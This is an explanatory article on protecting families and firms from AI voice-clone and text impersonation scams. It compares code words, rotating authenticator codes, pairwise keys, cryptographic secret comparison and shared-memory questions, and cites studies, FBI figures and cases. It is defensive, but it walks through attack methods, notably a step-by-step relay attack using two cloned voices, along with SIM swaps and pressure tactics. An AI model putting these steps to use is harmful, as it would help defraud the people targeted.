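# Trust anchors agreed in advance as a defence against AI impersonation

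## What is a trust anchor, and what has cheap impersonation changed?

Impersonation means posing as a particular person or organisation so that someone else will believe or obey the impostor. Authentication means checking that someone is who they claim to be. People who know each other do most of this without deliberate effort, usually by recognising a face at the door, a voice on the telephone or a habitual way of signing off a message. These signs worked because few people could reproduce them, but software that copies a voice or a writing style for a few dollars has made this much easier.

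A trust anchor is anything established in advance, such as a secret, a telephone number, a cryptographic key or a relationship, that a person can use to check a claim of identity.

Suppose a woman's phone rings, the screen shows her daughter's name, and a familiar voice says there has been an accident and she must send money within the hour. The name appears because the mother once saved her daughter's number. Saving it was enrolment, the step in which someone first sets up a trust anchor. If the daughter loses her phone and takes a new number, the mother has to replace the old entry, which is called recovery. Recovery needs its own evidence, since a stranger can also send a text announcing a new number. The phone line is the channel, the route a communication takes. Email and meeting in person are other channels.

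The mother has two anchors, her daughter's saved number and her memory of her daughter's voice, and she will probably treat their agreement as proof. But the calling side supplies the number that a phone displays, and a caller can falsify it, which is known as caller ID spoofing. *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings* (2025), a study of spoken alerts that precede suspicious calls, treats such spoofing as trivial to carry out. *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (2019), by Tu, Doupé and colleagues, reports ten telephone phishing experiments on 3,000 university participants who had no warning, in which a spoofed caller ID was highly effective. Telephone companies now use technical caller authentication to counter spoofing, but the mother still cannot take her daughter's name on the screen as proof.

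### The familiar voice as an anchor

A familiar voice fits the definition of a trust anchor well. People learn it over years of conversation, without deliberately memorising anything, and need no equipment to check it. But recognising people by voice was never fully reliable. *A model for person perception from familiar and unfamiliar voices*, a review of research on how people recognise speakers, reports that listeners can identify relatives, friends and celebrities by ear, but that accuracy varies with the recording and the listener. Longer recordings help with famous voices, while filtered sound or deliberate disguise generally makes recognition worse.

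The mother was protected more by how few people could imitate her daughter's voice than by how sharp her hearing was. A professional mimic might learn a president's voice, but had no reason to study a private citizen's. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) separates the question of whether a voice sounds like a certain person from the question of whether the words came from that person. People could merge the two while imitation was hard, because an answer to the first was a fair answer to the second.

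Cloning a voice now takes between a few seconds and a few minutes of recorded speech. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used the commercial service ElevenLabs to clone 220 speakers' voices from their responses to two recording prompts each. Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, a large collection of listeners' judgments about who is speaking, made each clone from a single real recording; the recordings in their collection averaged 11.6 seconds. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, used about four minutes per speaker. A voicemail greeting or a holiday video can supply the shorter amounts.

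Cloning a voice also takes little money or skill. Barrington and colleagues report that instant voice cloning costs as little as $5 a month, and they recount the best-known American case. In January 2024, tens of thousands of New Hampshire voters received a recorded call in President Biden's cloned voice telling them not to vote in the state's primary election. A political consultant had paid a professional magician and hypnotist $150 to make the audio.

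A fake distress call to a parent needs speech on demand, because a recording cannot answer questions. DFN's *AI Voice Cloning*, a consumer guide, describes two ways to produce it. The caller can type words for software to speak in the cloned voice, or talk through a program that changes their voice in real time. The script for these calls predates voice cloning. The supposed relative begs the victim to tell nobody, and a second caller posing as a lawyer or police officer may then take over and press for payment.

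### Writing style

People also recognise each other in writing, by vocabulary, punctuation, jokes and the kind of thing a friend would ask for. An impersonator can copy these from examples of the person's messages, or from a general idea of how a company director writes, without any audio. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which summarises complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes criminals using chat generators to produce official-sounding emails that mimic chief executives and instruct recipients to wire money. It also describes investment fraudsters generating thousands of conversations, each of which looks different to its target. A careful human forger could imitate one correspondent, but the software lets a single group imitate many, with little skill beyond asking for the text.

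There is less evidence that imitated writing fools people than that imitated voices do. The FBI describes the technique but does not measure how often recipients mistake an imitation for the real author. Interviews for Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), a survey report on fraud in the United States, suggest that the quality of the imitation often matters little. A woman in her twenties received a request for $60 from a friend's social media account, which a criminal had taken over. The friend had borrowed money before, and the message "didn't seem off". Another woman's father changed an employee's bank details because of a fraudulent email that arrived on payday, while he was busy issuing the wages. There is no evidence in either case that AI wrote the message. Both requests were plausible and too short to reveal much about the writer's style. An impostor using a chat generator can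 keep up the imitation through a longer exchange, where a clumsier writer would once have made a revealing mistake.

### Can listeners hear the difference?

In one of two experiments by Barrington and colleagues, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. The researchers did not tell them that some voices might be artificial, so they were in roughly the position of someone answering the phone. They took a clone for the real speaker about 80% of the time. They rarely confused two real speakers whom the researchers had paired for their similar voices, so they were not simply answering "same" every time.

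VIPBench contains a larger test of the same kind. Tang and Groh collected 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 public figures. When listeners compared a clone with its source, they heard two different people 41% of the time. The comparison with genuine recordings suggests that clones have not become easier to reject since 2025, although the 41% figure alone would suggest that they have.

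| Share of "same person" answers | Barrington and colleagues (median listener) | Tang and Groh (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Two recordings of one real speaker | 100% | 69% |
| A real recording and a clone of that speaker | 83% | 59% |
| Two different real speakers | 11% | 26% |

Listeners in VIPBench rejected nearly a third of the genuine pairs, probably because Tang and Groh took their clips from separate interviews and podcasts, so the microphone, the room and the speaker's mood all changed. Speakers in the earlier experiment had recorded themselves through one web application. VIPBench listeners matched a clone to the real speaker only ten percentage points less often than they matched two genuine clips. If the mother on the phone learned to hang up whenever her daughter sounded slightly wrong, she would catch some clones but also hang up on her real daughter, who may well sound wrong after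 a car accident.

Listeners might do better when they are looking for a fake. Barrington and colleagues told a second group of 300 people that some clips were artificial and asked them to sort real from generated. These listeners identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, where guessing would give 50%. Longer clips and unscripted speech improved the scores, so the researchers suggested asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions to keep them talking. The advantage was modest, and the participants had nothing to do but listen. In a similar test with 50 listeners, Lavan and colleagues found that clones could sound as real as human recordings, though not more real. They had removed breaths and hesitations from both sets, so neither sounded quite like an ordinary call.

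*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could distinguish synthetic voices from human ones in scam messages. The researchers wrote four short scripts (a bank warning, a tax demand, a lottery and a prize), had human and synthetic voices read each in calm and urgent versions, and played the resulting 16 clips to 22 participants. On average, participants labelled 37.5% of the clips correctly, but the researchers counted "unsure" answers as errors, which pulled the score below the 50% expected from guessing. Sensitivity is a better guide, because it compares how often participants called artificial clips artificial with how often they said the same of human ones. It was near zero, meaning they could barely tell the two apart. Most participants treated pauses, "um" and emotional delivery as signs of a human speaker, but the scripts gave the human and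 synthetic voices the same hesitations.

That experiment used stock commercial voices that no participant knew, so the results apply more to a caller claiming to be from a bank than to one claiming to be the listener's daughter. They are also evidence against training as a remedy. The nine of 22 participants who had taken part in security awareness programmes got about 6.4 of 16 clips right on average, compared with 6.0 for the whole group. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* tested practice on the voices themselves and found that brief training changed listeners' brain responses to artificial speech but did not improve their answers.

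### When the listener knows the speaker

Nearly all of this evidence concerns strangers. Even in VIPBench, which includes celebrity voices, 78% of the judgments came from trials in which the listener did not identify the reference speaker by name. A mother who has heard her daughter's voice for decades may notice a rhythm or vowel that a paid participant would miss.

One recent study is somewhat reassuring about voice cloning, though it answers a different question. In *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design*, Kuch, van Lier and colleagues (2026) tested whether people attribute someone's personality to an animated figure that speaks in that person's cloned voice. They had 17 students rate their lecturer from memory, then rate a figure that spoke once in the lecturer's cloned voice and once in an unknown voice. A second experiment repeated this with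 65 followers of two social media creators. The cloned voice mostly did not move ratings of the figure towards those of the real person. Likability and agreeableness shifted among the students, but only extraversion did among the followers. Trust, measured only among the followers, did not shift reliably. Participants often recognised the voice and remarked on how it differed from the original.

A cloned familiar voice is a weaker cue than some people had feared, at least when it comes from a stiff cartoon face that nobody could mistake for the lecturer. This may not hold for phone calls, where there is no face to undermine the voice and the listener is not completing a personality questionnaire.

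The experiment closest to the mother's situation is *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), a small study named after a reaction such a scam can provoke.

The researchers recruited seven pairs of relatives or friends. One member of each pair gave a voice for cloning, and the other received a scam call in that voice from the familiar number. The combination was highly effective at persuading people to do what the caller asked. Participants in both roles thought the scam would work best in a family emergency, and the only immediate defence they could think of was a code word agreed within the family. The sample is too small to estimate how often such calls would succeed in the wider population, but the study shows that the two anchors in the mother's call can fail together, even when the listener knows the speaker well.

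Victims' accounts support this. In *Experiencing Deceptive AI*, Zhang, Xian and Schaub interviewed seven people about deepfake fraud, which uses AI-generated media. During the scams, they relied on familiar voices and social context and did not verify who was calling. They believed impersonations of moderately familiar people more readily, which suggests that impersonating a colleague or cousin may work better than impersonating a daughter.

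### How much money is involved

The FBI counted AI-related losses for the first time in its report on 2025, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The bureau received 22,364 AI-related complaints, with losses of about $893 million, or roughly 4% of the $20.9 billion that people reported losing to all internet crime.

Family distress calls made up a very small part of the losses, at a little over $5 million. Investment scams accounted for more than $632 million and often used generated videos of celebrities or executives whom the victim had never met and could not have agreed on a private anchor with. Businesses reported just over $30 million in AI-related email fraud, which is low compared with single cases abroad, such as the roughly $25 million fraud against the engineering company Arup.

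These totals could be too high or too low. The FBI labels any complaint that refers to AI as "AI Related", whether or not a criminal used AI to impersonate someone. But many victims never learn that a voice or message was artificial, and many never file a complaint.

Gallup tried to measure unreported losses by surveying 5,173 American adults. It estimated that individuals lost about $68 billion to scams of every type in 2025, compared with $16 billion reported to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Only 13% of victims had told the commission or federal law enforcement. The Consumer Federation of America put the total much higher, at $148.2 billion, including $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams* (2026). Both of the federation's figures are about seven times the FBI's, so it seems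 to have applied the same multiplier to both rather than measuring AI fraud separately. Multiplying the reported losses from distress calls by seven would give about $35 million. Nobody knows whether seven is the right factor for these calls, but it would have to be far larger for cloned relatives to be a leading source of loss. The stronger reasons to protect families are how badly a single call can hurt a household and how cheap the calls have become to make.

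### Five ways to defeat an anchor

Impostors can still try to deceive people after a better trust anchor replaces the voice. They have five options against any anchor, whether it is a secret word, a telephone number or a cryptographic key.

An impostor can guess the answer to a secret question. If a mother asks a caller who claims to be her daughter for the name of the family dog, an impostor who has looked at the daughter's photographs online may get it right on the first attempt.

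Stealing the anchor is more reliable. A criminal may find a secret in an old email, or take over the daughter's real account so that messages come from the genuine address, as happened to the friend in Gallup's interview. Voice cloning is also a form of theft, because the daughter gives away a sample of her voice whenever she speaks in public, and she can't change her voice as she could a password.

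In a relay attack, the impostor doesn't need to know the secret beforehand. While talking to the mother as the daughter, the impostor contacts the daughter as the mother, asks her the mother's question, and passes her answer back. The mother can therefore end up trusting the impostor even when the secret is strong and the answer is correct.

An impostor can also replace the anchor during recovery. A simple way is to text from an unknown number and claim that it is the daughter's new phone. In a SIM swap, which is more powerful, a criminal persuades a mobile company to transfer the daughter's service to the criminal's phone. Calls to her old, correct number then reach the criminal. The FBI received 971 complaints of SIM swaps in 2025, with losses of about $17.4 million. Recovery is an attractive target because it exists for people who have lost their usual proof, so whoever runs it must accept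 something else.

Finally, the impostor can persuade the victim to skip the check. This requires no knowledge of the anchor and works equally well whether the anchor is weak or strong. The urgency and the lawyer who comes on the line with payment instructions both push the mother to pay without checking, and the plea to tell nobody keeps her from hanging up and ringing her daughter.

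## Can an agreed code word expose an impostor?

A code word is the simplest kind of shared secret, which is information known only to the people who check each other. They agree on the word in advance and later speak or type it to identify themselves. Recordings of the daughter's voice do not contain it, so an impostor who has cloned her voice perfectly still has to get the word some other way.

The mother and daughter choose the word while they are together. Scientific American's *Defend Yourself against AI Impostor Scams with a Safe Word* advises people to share it in person and memorise it. When the call about the accident comes, the mother asks for the word before she discusses money, without saying it herself or giving hints. If the caller gives the wrong word or makes excuses, she hangs up and tries to reach her daughter another way.

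### What a correct answer proves

A correct answer proves that the caller knows the word or is in touch with someone who does. The caller will usually be the daughter, but anyone else who has learned the word can also say it.

A correct code word also doesn't show that the request is legitimate. If a fake police officer has convinced the real daughter that she owes bail money, she will give the right word and pass on his demand in good faith. She would also give the right word if a kidnapper were forcing her to call. A family could agree on a second word that means "I am in danger", but a frightened person would then have to remember two words and not mix them up.

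A wrong answer is also inconclusive. The daughter may have forgotten the word or be concussed, and news of a real accident often comes from a nurse or police officer who never knew it. A wrong answer is therefore a reason for the mother to check elsewhere before she pays, not proof that her daughter is safe at work.

### Guessing the word

The odds of guessing a code word depend on how the family picked it. The family can pick one at random by rolling a die five times and looking up the result in a list of 7,776 words, one for each possible sequence of rolls (6 × 6 × 6 × 6 × 6). An impostor with the same list has one chance in 7,776 of guessing the word on the first attempt. If the mother allows three attempts, the impostor's chance rises to one in 2,592.

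A computer can try all 7,776 words on the list in an instant, so a single word makes a poor password for a file that a thief can copy. On the telephone, however, an impostor has to say each guess to a person who can hang up, so one random word is enough if the mother does not let the caller keep guessing.

Now suppose each family uses its dog's name, and one dog in every hundred has the most popular name. An impostor who knows nothing about the families and tries that name on 10,000 of them will be right about 100 times, compared with once or twice if each family used a random word.

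Families still prefer meaningful words because they are easier to remember. Staff at Scientific American described using a private pet name, a story from a father's childhood and a word left over from school days. A stranger might find any of these hard to guess, but nobody can calculate the odds, which depend on who has heard the story and whether anyone has posted it. One editor's partner rejected every suggestion by imagining how a hostage-taker might say it by accident. His objection is a good reason to avoid words such as "hospital" or "lawyer", which scam callers use anyway. If the dice produce one of these words, the family can roll again.

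### How families lose the word

Every use of a fixed code word risks revealing it to someone else. A passenger on the same train may overhear it, or a caller may record it. *Fixed family code words and shared rotating codes* (2026), a news report comparing the two methods, points out that anyone who hears a fixed word can use it later. A family that has used its word in a real emergency therefore needs to agree on a new one, preferably in person.

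Typing the word into a chat is riskier, because every member of the chat then has a copy. When one Scientific American editor suggested that their family choose a question with a secret answer, a relative immediately gave the answer away in a group text, and they had to start again. If they had kept that answer, a criminal who later took over any of their accounts could have found it by scrolling back.

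Impostors can also get the word by letting the victim say it first. The fraud-prevention site Stay Safe Online describes a caller who says "It's your grandson" and, when the grandmother asks "Timmy?", pretends to be Timmy. A caller who says "You remember our word, don't you?" may get a code word in the same way. *Fixed family code words and shared rotating codes* reports that the chief executive of the Identity Theft Resource Center, an American nonprofit, told CBS News of incidents in which the victim said the code word first. The remedy is a rule that the caller must say the word first.

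A more patient impostor could first phone the daughter in her mother's cloned voice, claim to have forgotten the word, and later use the daughter's answer to deceive the mother. Families have no helpdesk for recovering a forgotten word, so they need to agree beforehand that nobody will repeat it over the phone, even if the person asking sounds embarrassed. The request could also come from someone posing as an institution. Starling Bank, whose British campaign *Safe Phrases* encourages people to agree on such words, promises never to ask customers for theirs.

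### The relay attack, step by step

Suppose the family's word is "walrus", which they chose with dice and have never written down. The mother and daughter have each agreed to say it whenever the other asks. To relay it from one to the other, the criminals need both women on the phone at once.

1. The impostor calls the mother in the daughter's cloned voice, describes an accident and asks for money.
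2. An accomplice calls the daughter in the mother's cloned voice.
3. The mother asks her caller for the word.
4. The accomplice asks the daughter for the word.
5. The daughter says "walrus", because her mother appears to be following the family's rule.
6. The impostor repeats "walrus" to the mother, who now believes she is talking to her daughter.

Both women kept to their agreement. The rule that only callers say the word makes a relay harder. When the criminals place both calls, each woman waits for the other person to say the word, and neither reveals it. To get round this, the accomplice must persuade the daughter to place a call herself, perhaps by texting her from an unknown number and claiming it is her mother's new phone. If she rings it, she is the caller, and the rule requires her to say the word.

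A relay takes more work than an ordinary scam call, because the criminals need two cloned voices and both relatives must answer at about the same time. An executive at the security company F5 told CBS News that scammers work through thousands of people looking for bad security, so anyone who takes reasonable precautions will probably be fine. This is plausible for criminals who call a long list of numbers, but a criminal who targets one wealthy family has more reason to make the effort. Software that can hold both conversations would also remove the need for an accomplice.

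### A code that changes every 30 seconds

In November 2026 Terence Eden proposed on his blog, shkspr.mobi, that families share a changing code instead of a fixed word. His family had an emergency password when he was a child. As *Fixed family code words and shared rotating codes* reported that December, he noted that people forget such passwords, that strangers can overhear them and that a trusted friend might give one away. His alternative uses an authenticator app, a phone program that produces six-digit codes for signing in to websites.

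To set it up, one relative generates a secret key and displays it as a QR code, a square barcode that phones can read. Everyone in the family scans it, and their phones then show the same digits at the same time. Eden had explained in *Is it OK to share 2FA secrets?* (2024) that several people can scan the same QR code, describing how he shared account codes with his wife. The phones do not need to contact one another. Each phone counts the 30-second intervals since a fixed date, combines that count with the key in a one-way calculation, and keeps six digits of the result. Someone who overhears one code cannot feasibly use it to work out the key or the next code.

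Suppose the phones show 482913. The mother asks the caller for the first three digits and hears "482". The caller then asks her for the last three, and she answers "913". If she had read out all six digits, an impostor without the app could have told her they were correct. Splitting the code makes each person supply digits that the other has not said, and lets both finish without waiting for a new code.

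Splitting the code makes it easier to guess. A blind guess at three digits has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, compared with one in a million for all six. Eden considers this risk acceptable, but it is nearly eight times the risk with a random word from the dice list, so resistance to guessing is not a reason to prefer the changing code.

The better reason is that the code expires. If the mother says it first or a stranger overhears it, it stops working when the next code appears. The family can also practise on ordinary calls, as Eden recommends, without giving away the secret. One Scientific American editor already used the same split with his brother, opening with "Hey, buddy, what's your number?"

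#### What the changing code leaves open

A live relay works almost as before. The accomplice gets "482" from the daughter, and the impostor reads it to the mother and asks for the other half. The mother answers "913", and the accomplice gives that to the daughter. Because the digits change, someone who planned to use them the next day would fail, but two people on open lines have ample time to relay them.

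The code also proves less about the caller than a family might assume. As Eden put it, "You have verified the code, but not the person". A thief with an unlocked phone can read out the code, and each additional relative who holds the key adds another phone that a thief could take.

Relatives can also impersonate each other, because everyone holds the same key. *Fixed family code words and shared rotating codes* suggests a separate code for each person, but this only works if each pair of people has its own key. Otherwise, a brother who holds his sister's key to check her codes can read those codes out to their mother and pose as his sister.

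*Pairwise Authentication of Humans* (Schneier, 2025) describes a web page that creates a shared key for two people. Alice and Bob sit at one computer and each scan a QR code containing the key, which Alice's phone labels "Bob" and Bob's phone labels "Alice". When Alice later wants to check Bob, she asks him for all six digits of the code on his phone. A family of six would need 15 keys, with five on each phone. That takes a lot of scanning, but a thief who stole Bob's phone could pose only as Bob, and only to people who had set up a key with him.

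Readers of Schneier's blog raised two further problems. One imagined software that intercepts a genuine call, splits it into two separate conversations, inserts a fraudulent request, and then reconnects the callers. They would pass a check at the start of the call, but that would not protect them from the later request. Another reader pointed out that the method fails when Bob rings from an unknown number because someone has stolen his phone. Scammers often make similar claims, and Eden begins his post with a text from a supposed child who has broken a phone and has a new number. A daughter whose phone really is broken cannot read out a code from it, but she can still give a code word such as "walrus".

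The two methods therefore suit different people. A fixed word is easy for an elderly parent to use and still works if a phone is lost, while a changing code suits relatives who already use authenticator apps and want to practise often. A family can use both, but the mother must then not accept one from a caller who has failed the other.

### Comparing secrets without saying them

With both of these methods, one person tells the other a secret, and an impostor who hears it can pass it on. Software can instead compare two secrets without sending either of them. Sending a scrambled version of the word would not protect it, because an impostor who received it could scramble all 7,776 words on the list and look for a match.

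The socialist millionaires' protocol avoids this. Its name comes from a puzzle in which two millionaires want to learn whether they are equally rich without revealing their wealth. Off-the-Record Messaging (OTR), an encryption system for online chat, uses the protocol to let people check who they are talking to.

The mother and daughter each type the word, and their devices convert the entries into numbers, *m* and *d*. The devices then use a kind of arithmetic in which raising a number to a power is easy but working out which power somebody used is impractical. They start from a public number, *g*.

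1. The devices jointly create two more numbers, *h* and *k*, by raising *g* to secret powers. Each device contributes part of each power, so neither knows the whole of it.
2. The mother's device picks a random number *r* and sends k^r and g^r × h^m. The daughter's device picks a random number *s* and sends k^s and g^s × h^d. The random numbers hide the words.
3. Each device divides the daughter's longer value by the mother's, which gives g^(s−r) × h^(d−m). If the words match, *d* − *m* is zero, the *h* part becomes 1, and only g^(s−r) remains.
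4. The devices take turns raising this result to their own parts of the power that produced *k*. If the words match, they end up with k^(s−r).
5. They compare this with k^s divided by k^r, which always equals k^(s−r). If the two agree, the words are the same. If not, the devices learn only that the words differ.

Each device also sends mathematical proofs that it has followed the rules, so an impostor cannot learn more by submitting specially chosen numbers. An impostor can still type a guess, but each run of the protocol tests only one. If the word was picked at random from the list, the chance that a guess is right is again one in 7,776.

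OTR also defends against the relay. Before the comparison, it mixes each typed word with data identifying the encryption keys on that connection. An impostor between the two women has one connection to the mother and another to the daughter, with different keys on each. Even if both women type "walrus", their devices will compare different numbers and the check will fail. This protection fails if the impostor persuades the daughter to send the word in an ordinary message.

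People may struggle to use the software even if the mathematics is sound. Stedman, Yoshida and Goldberg tested this in *A User Study of Off-the-Record Messaging* (2008) by having people talk through what they were doing as they used OTR with Pidgin, a chat program. Although the designers had wanted to spare users from having to understand encryption keys, the researchers found flaws that could confuse people, make the program unusable or even reduce their security. Both people also need compatible software before the suspicious message arrives, so the method cannot help a mother who answers an ordinary phone.

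### Remembering to ask

A code word only works if someone asks for it. LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues (2025), in *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults*, held six focus groups with 37 residents, aged 70 to 94, of an independent living facility in the northeastern United States. Many had already agreed on code words with their families, and others suggested asking a question that only a relative could answer. The residents considered both a strong protection, but the researchers noted that a person must first suspect the call, which becomes harder as the imitation improves.

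Some participants "couldn't believe" that they would fall for a cloned voice. Others, especially people who had lost money to scams before, were afraid of making a mistake. Confidence may be more dangerous than fear, because people who trust their ear have no reason to ask for the code word when the voice sounds right. However, the focus groups only recorded what people said they would do, and no one tested them afterwards with a call.

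A code word helps only if the person who gets the call remembers to ask for it. Callers demanded a ransom from Jennifer DeStefano using an imitation of her 15-year-old daughter's voice. In written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, she asked how often anyone had stopped a loved one in despair to check their identity, and answered "more than likely, never". Hany Farid, who studies audio deepfakes at the University of California, Berkeley, has a code word with his wife. He told Scientific American that the method is hard to subvert, assuming people are clear-headed enough to remember to ask.

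Some callers try to keep the victim from asking for a code word. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) describes a call that Deborah Del Mastro, a Californian, received from an unknown number one morning in May. A man said that a drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter, and played a voice that sobbed and apologised before it cut off. He then ordered Del Mastro not to speak. He kept her on the phone for five hours while she wired $5,400 to Mexico from several places. She learned that the kidnapping was fake when she rang her daughter, who had been at work all day.

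A code word could have exposed this fraud if she had been able to demand that her daughter say it, because the man had only a short clip to play. But a parent who believes that speaking may get her child killed is unlikely to test the kidnapper. Families would need to have discussed this particular scam beforehand and agreed that a real hostage would want them to ask for the word.

CBS News advises people always to ask for the safe word before transferring money. This helps because the mother then doesn't have to judge whether her daughter sounds odd, which listeners do badly. She only has to notice that someone wants a payment. Her daughter must accept the question even when the request is real, such as when she has left her purse at home.

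Practice helps people remember both the word and the question. Farid suggests that couples quiz each other occasionally, because people use a code word much less than a computer password and easily forget it. If the word is fixed, quizzing is safest face to face.

### How many families have one

Two commercial surveys give some idea of how many people have taken the advice. Both relied on what respondents said about themselves.

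| Survey | Who paid | Respondents | Have a code word |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, September 2025 | BNZ, a bank | 1,070 adults | 7% |
| United States, United Kingdom, Germany, Austria and Switzerland, March 2026 | Malwarebytes, a security software company | 1,500 adults | 18% |

Scoop's *AI Scam Fears Drive Shift In New Zealanders’ Online Behaviour* reports the bank's survey results. In the survey, 53% of people were worried about voice cloning, more than seven times the share who had a safe word. Malwarebytes' *2026 AI Scams* (2026) reports a similar gap, with 81% worried that someone would steal their family's likeness.

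The difference between 7% and 18% is too large to be sampling error, but the surveys covered different countries and recruited people differently, so it does not show that code words became more popular in six months. Both sponsors also have an interest in the subject. Malwarebytes sells scam detection and identity protection, which alarming figures help to sell, but it has no obvious reason to exaggerate how many families have a free alternative. Neither survey reported how many people could still remember the word or had ever asked for it. The share of families in which a code word would work is probably lower than either figure.

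People may be more likely to adopt a code word after a scare. In *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), a study of how blind and low-vision people prove their identity to government services, one participant described fake family emergency calls to older adults in her circle. Her family then set up code words without guidance from any institution. Another participant said she could not tell cloned voices from real ones, and worried that people who cannot use visual checks depend on the channel most exposed to AI. A spoken code word requires no sight, screen or special equipment, so it is more accessible than most defences against impersonation.

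### Do code words prevent losses?

None of these studies compared the losses of families with and without a code word. The focus groups recorded opinions and the surveys measured adoption. In the small cloned-relative experiment, participants could think of no immediate defence other than a code word, but the experiment did not test whether one would have worked. So the case for code words is based on the logic of the exchange and a few accounts of how it goes wrong.

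Counting how often families with a code word stop impostors would not show whether the word works, because these families have talked about scams and are probably more careful in other ways. Many impersonation attempts also fail without a code word. Wang, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *I Don't Think It's a Scam*, used language models to classify 13,082 Reddit posts about scams against older people. Of the posts about family impersonation whose outcome they classified, 65.6% described someone stopping the scam before any money was lost, compared with 14.4% for romance scams and 13.8% for investment scams. In one case, an uncle kept the caller talking before revealing that he had never had children.

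These percentages do not measure how often scams fail in general, since people may post about a narrow escape more readily than a humiliating loss. But they suggest that a family with a code word that avoids a loss might have avoided it anyway. Starling Bank cites a survey in which 28% of British people believed a voice-cloning scam had targeted them in the past year, but says its own customers have not reported voice cloning as an issue. With no reported cases to start from, the bank cannot show that its campaign reduced them.

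A proper trial would assign some families at random to agree on a word, then compare their losses with those of other families. It would have to be very large. If one family in 1,000 lost money to a false relative each year, a group of 10,000 families without a word would have only about ten losses a year. A cheaper study could place staged calls to people who had consented well in advance, and count how many ask for the word, how many say it before the caller does and how many pay anyway.

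Even without a trial, the advice to agree on a code word is easy to defend, because it takes a few minutes to follow and families who pay an impostor rarely get the money back. Of the Reddit posts that stated an outcome after a loss, only 5.5% reported recovering any money. The main danger is that a family relies on the word too heavily and pays anyone who knows it.

The FBI recommends code words in two public warnings. *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) lists a secret family word or phrase first among its tips, and advises people to hang up, look up the organisation that supposedly called, and ring it directly. *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) concerns criminals who pose as politicians and officials, sometimes to those officials' relatives and acquaintances. It repeats the advice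 about a secret word and tells people to confirm contact details independently before sending money to someone they know.

Combining the two checks makes sense because a criminal who has stolen the word may not be able to answer the daughter's real phone. The evidence gives less support to another tip in both warnings, to listen closely to a caller's tone and choice of words. According to the 2025 warning itself, cloned and real voices can sound nearly identical.

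Each warning covers the code word in a single sentence. The FBI does not tell families to choose a word that is hard to guess, have the caller say it first, keep it out of group chats, or replace it after use. Police and consumer bodies in Taiwan, Hong Kong and Japan also recommend agreeing on a word. Most known failures happen after the family has agreed on one, when a relative says it too early or is too frightened to ask for it.

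## Can questions about shared memories do the same job?

Family members who have never agreed on a code word can still check each other's identity by asking about shared memories. A mother might ask her daughter what they argued about at Easter. She can ask about something different each time, so an eavesdropper who hears one answer gains little. The daughter can answer even if she has lost her phone.

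One of the older adults in the focus groups run by LaRubbio and colleagues had already got rid of an impostor in roughly this way. When she asked the caller's name, he said, "grandma, you don't know my name?" She answered that she had three grandsons and asked which one he was. Her question was a weak test of knowledge, since a blind guess had a one in three chance of being right, but the caller hung up, apparently preferring to try someone else.

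### The Ferrari call

A better question ended a more elaborate attempt in July 2024. Bloomberg's *Ferrari Narrowly Dodges Deepfake Scam Simulating Deal-Hungry CEO* (2024), which ITPro Today and TopAuto also carried, describes how a Ferrari executive received WhatsApp messages about a big acquisition. They seemed to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, but the number and profile picture were unfamiliar. On the phone, a caller who sounded like Vigna said he was using another number because the matter was confidential. He said that the deal might run into problems related to China and that he needed a currency hedge, a transaction that protects against changes in exchange rates.

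The voice had Vigna's southern Italian accent, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Ferrari Hit the Brakes on a Deepfake CEO*, but the executive noticed something slightly mechanical in the intonation. He apologised, said he needed to identify the caller, and asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier. The correct answer was *Decalogue of Complexity*, by Alberto Felice De Toni, but the caller hung up.

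The executive was already suspicious when he asked, so the case does not show that people will think to ask a question when the voice is flawless. MIT Sloan Management Review describes the question as one only Vigna could answer, but anyone else Vigna had recommended the book to could also have answered it. Reporters are also more likely to hear about a question that worked than about one that an impostor answered correctly.

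### Buterin's argument

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had recommended such questions five months earlier. *Vitalik's new article* (Buterin, 2024) responded to the theft of $25 million from a company whose employee had joined a video call with deepfakes of his colleagues. Buterin thought that relying on digital signatures, as many people in cryptocurrency would, missed the reason for involving other people in a payment. A digital signature proves that the sender of a message holds a particular private key.

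His example is a shared wallet that releases money only after several people approve. The co-signers guard against a thief who has stolen the owner's key, or a kidnapper who is forcing the owner to use it. If they approve any request that carries the owner's signature, a thief with that one key can take everything. The co-signers therefore need evidence about the person, which a memory can provide because it is not stored with the key.

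Buterin advises asking about something that both people should remember, that is hard to guess, and that cannot be found on the internet or, ideally, in hacked company and government databases. He suggests asking where the two of you last had dinner and what your friend ate, or which friend told a joke about an ancient politician. He prefers small details to major events because outsiders are less likely to come across them. If a question has only a few plausible answers, he adds another question.

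He does not want people to rely on questions alone. His other suggestions include a passphrase agreed in person, an emergency word for someone under threat, and confirming a payment address through several channels. He would also delay large, irreversible payments by several hours, which gives people time to notice tricks that a correct answer from the real manager would not expose. For example, an impostor may pose as a manager at one stage of an approval and as the recipient at another, or slip a false address into a genuine request.

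Buterin says he has used security questions for years and no longer finds them awkward. His account is useful evidence of how the habit feels, but he gives no figures on how often impostors answer correctly or friends get the answers wrong.

### What studies of security questions measured

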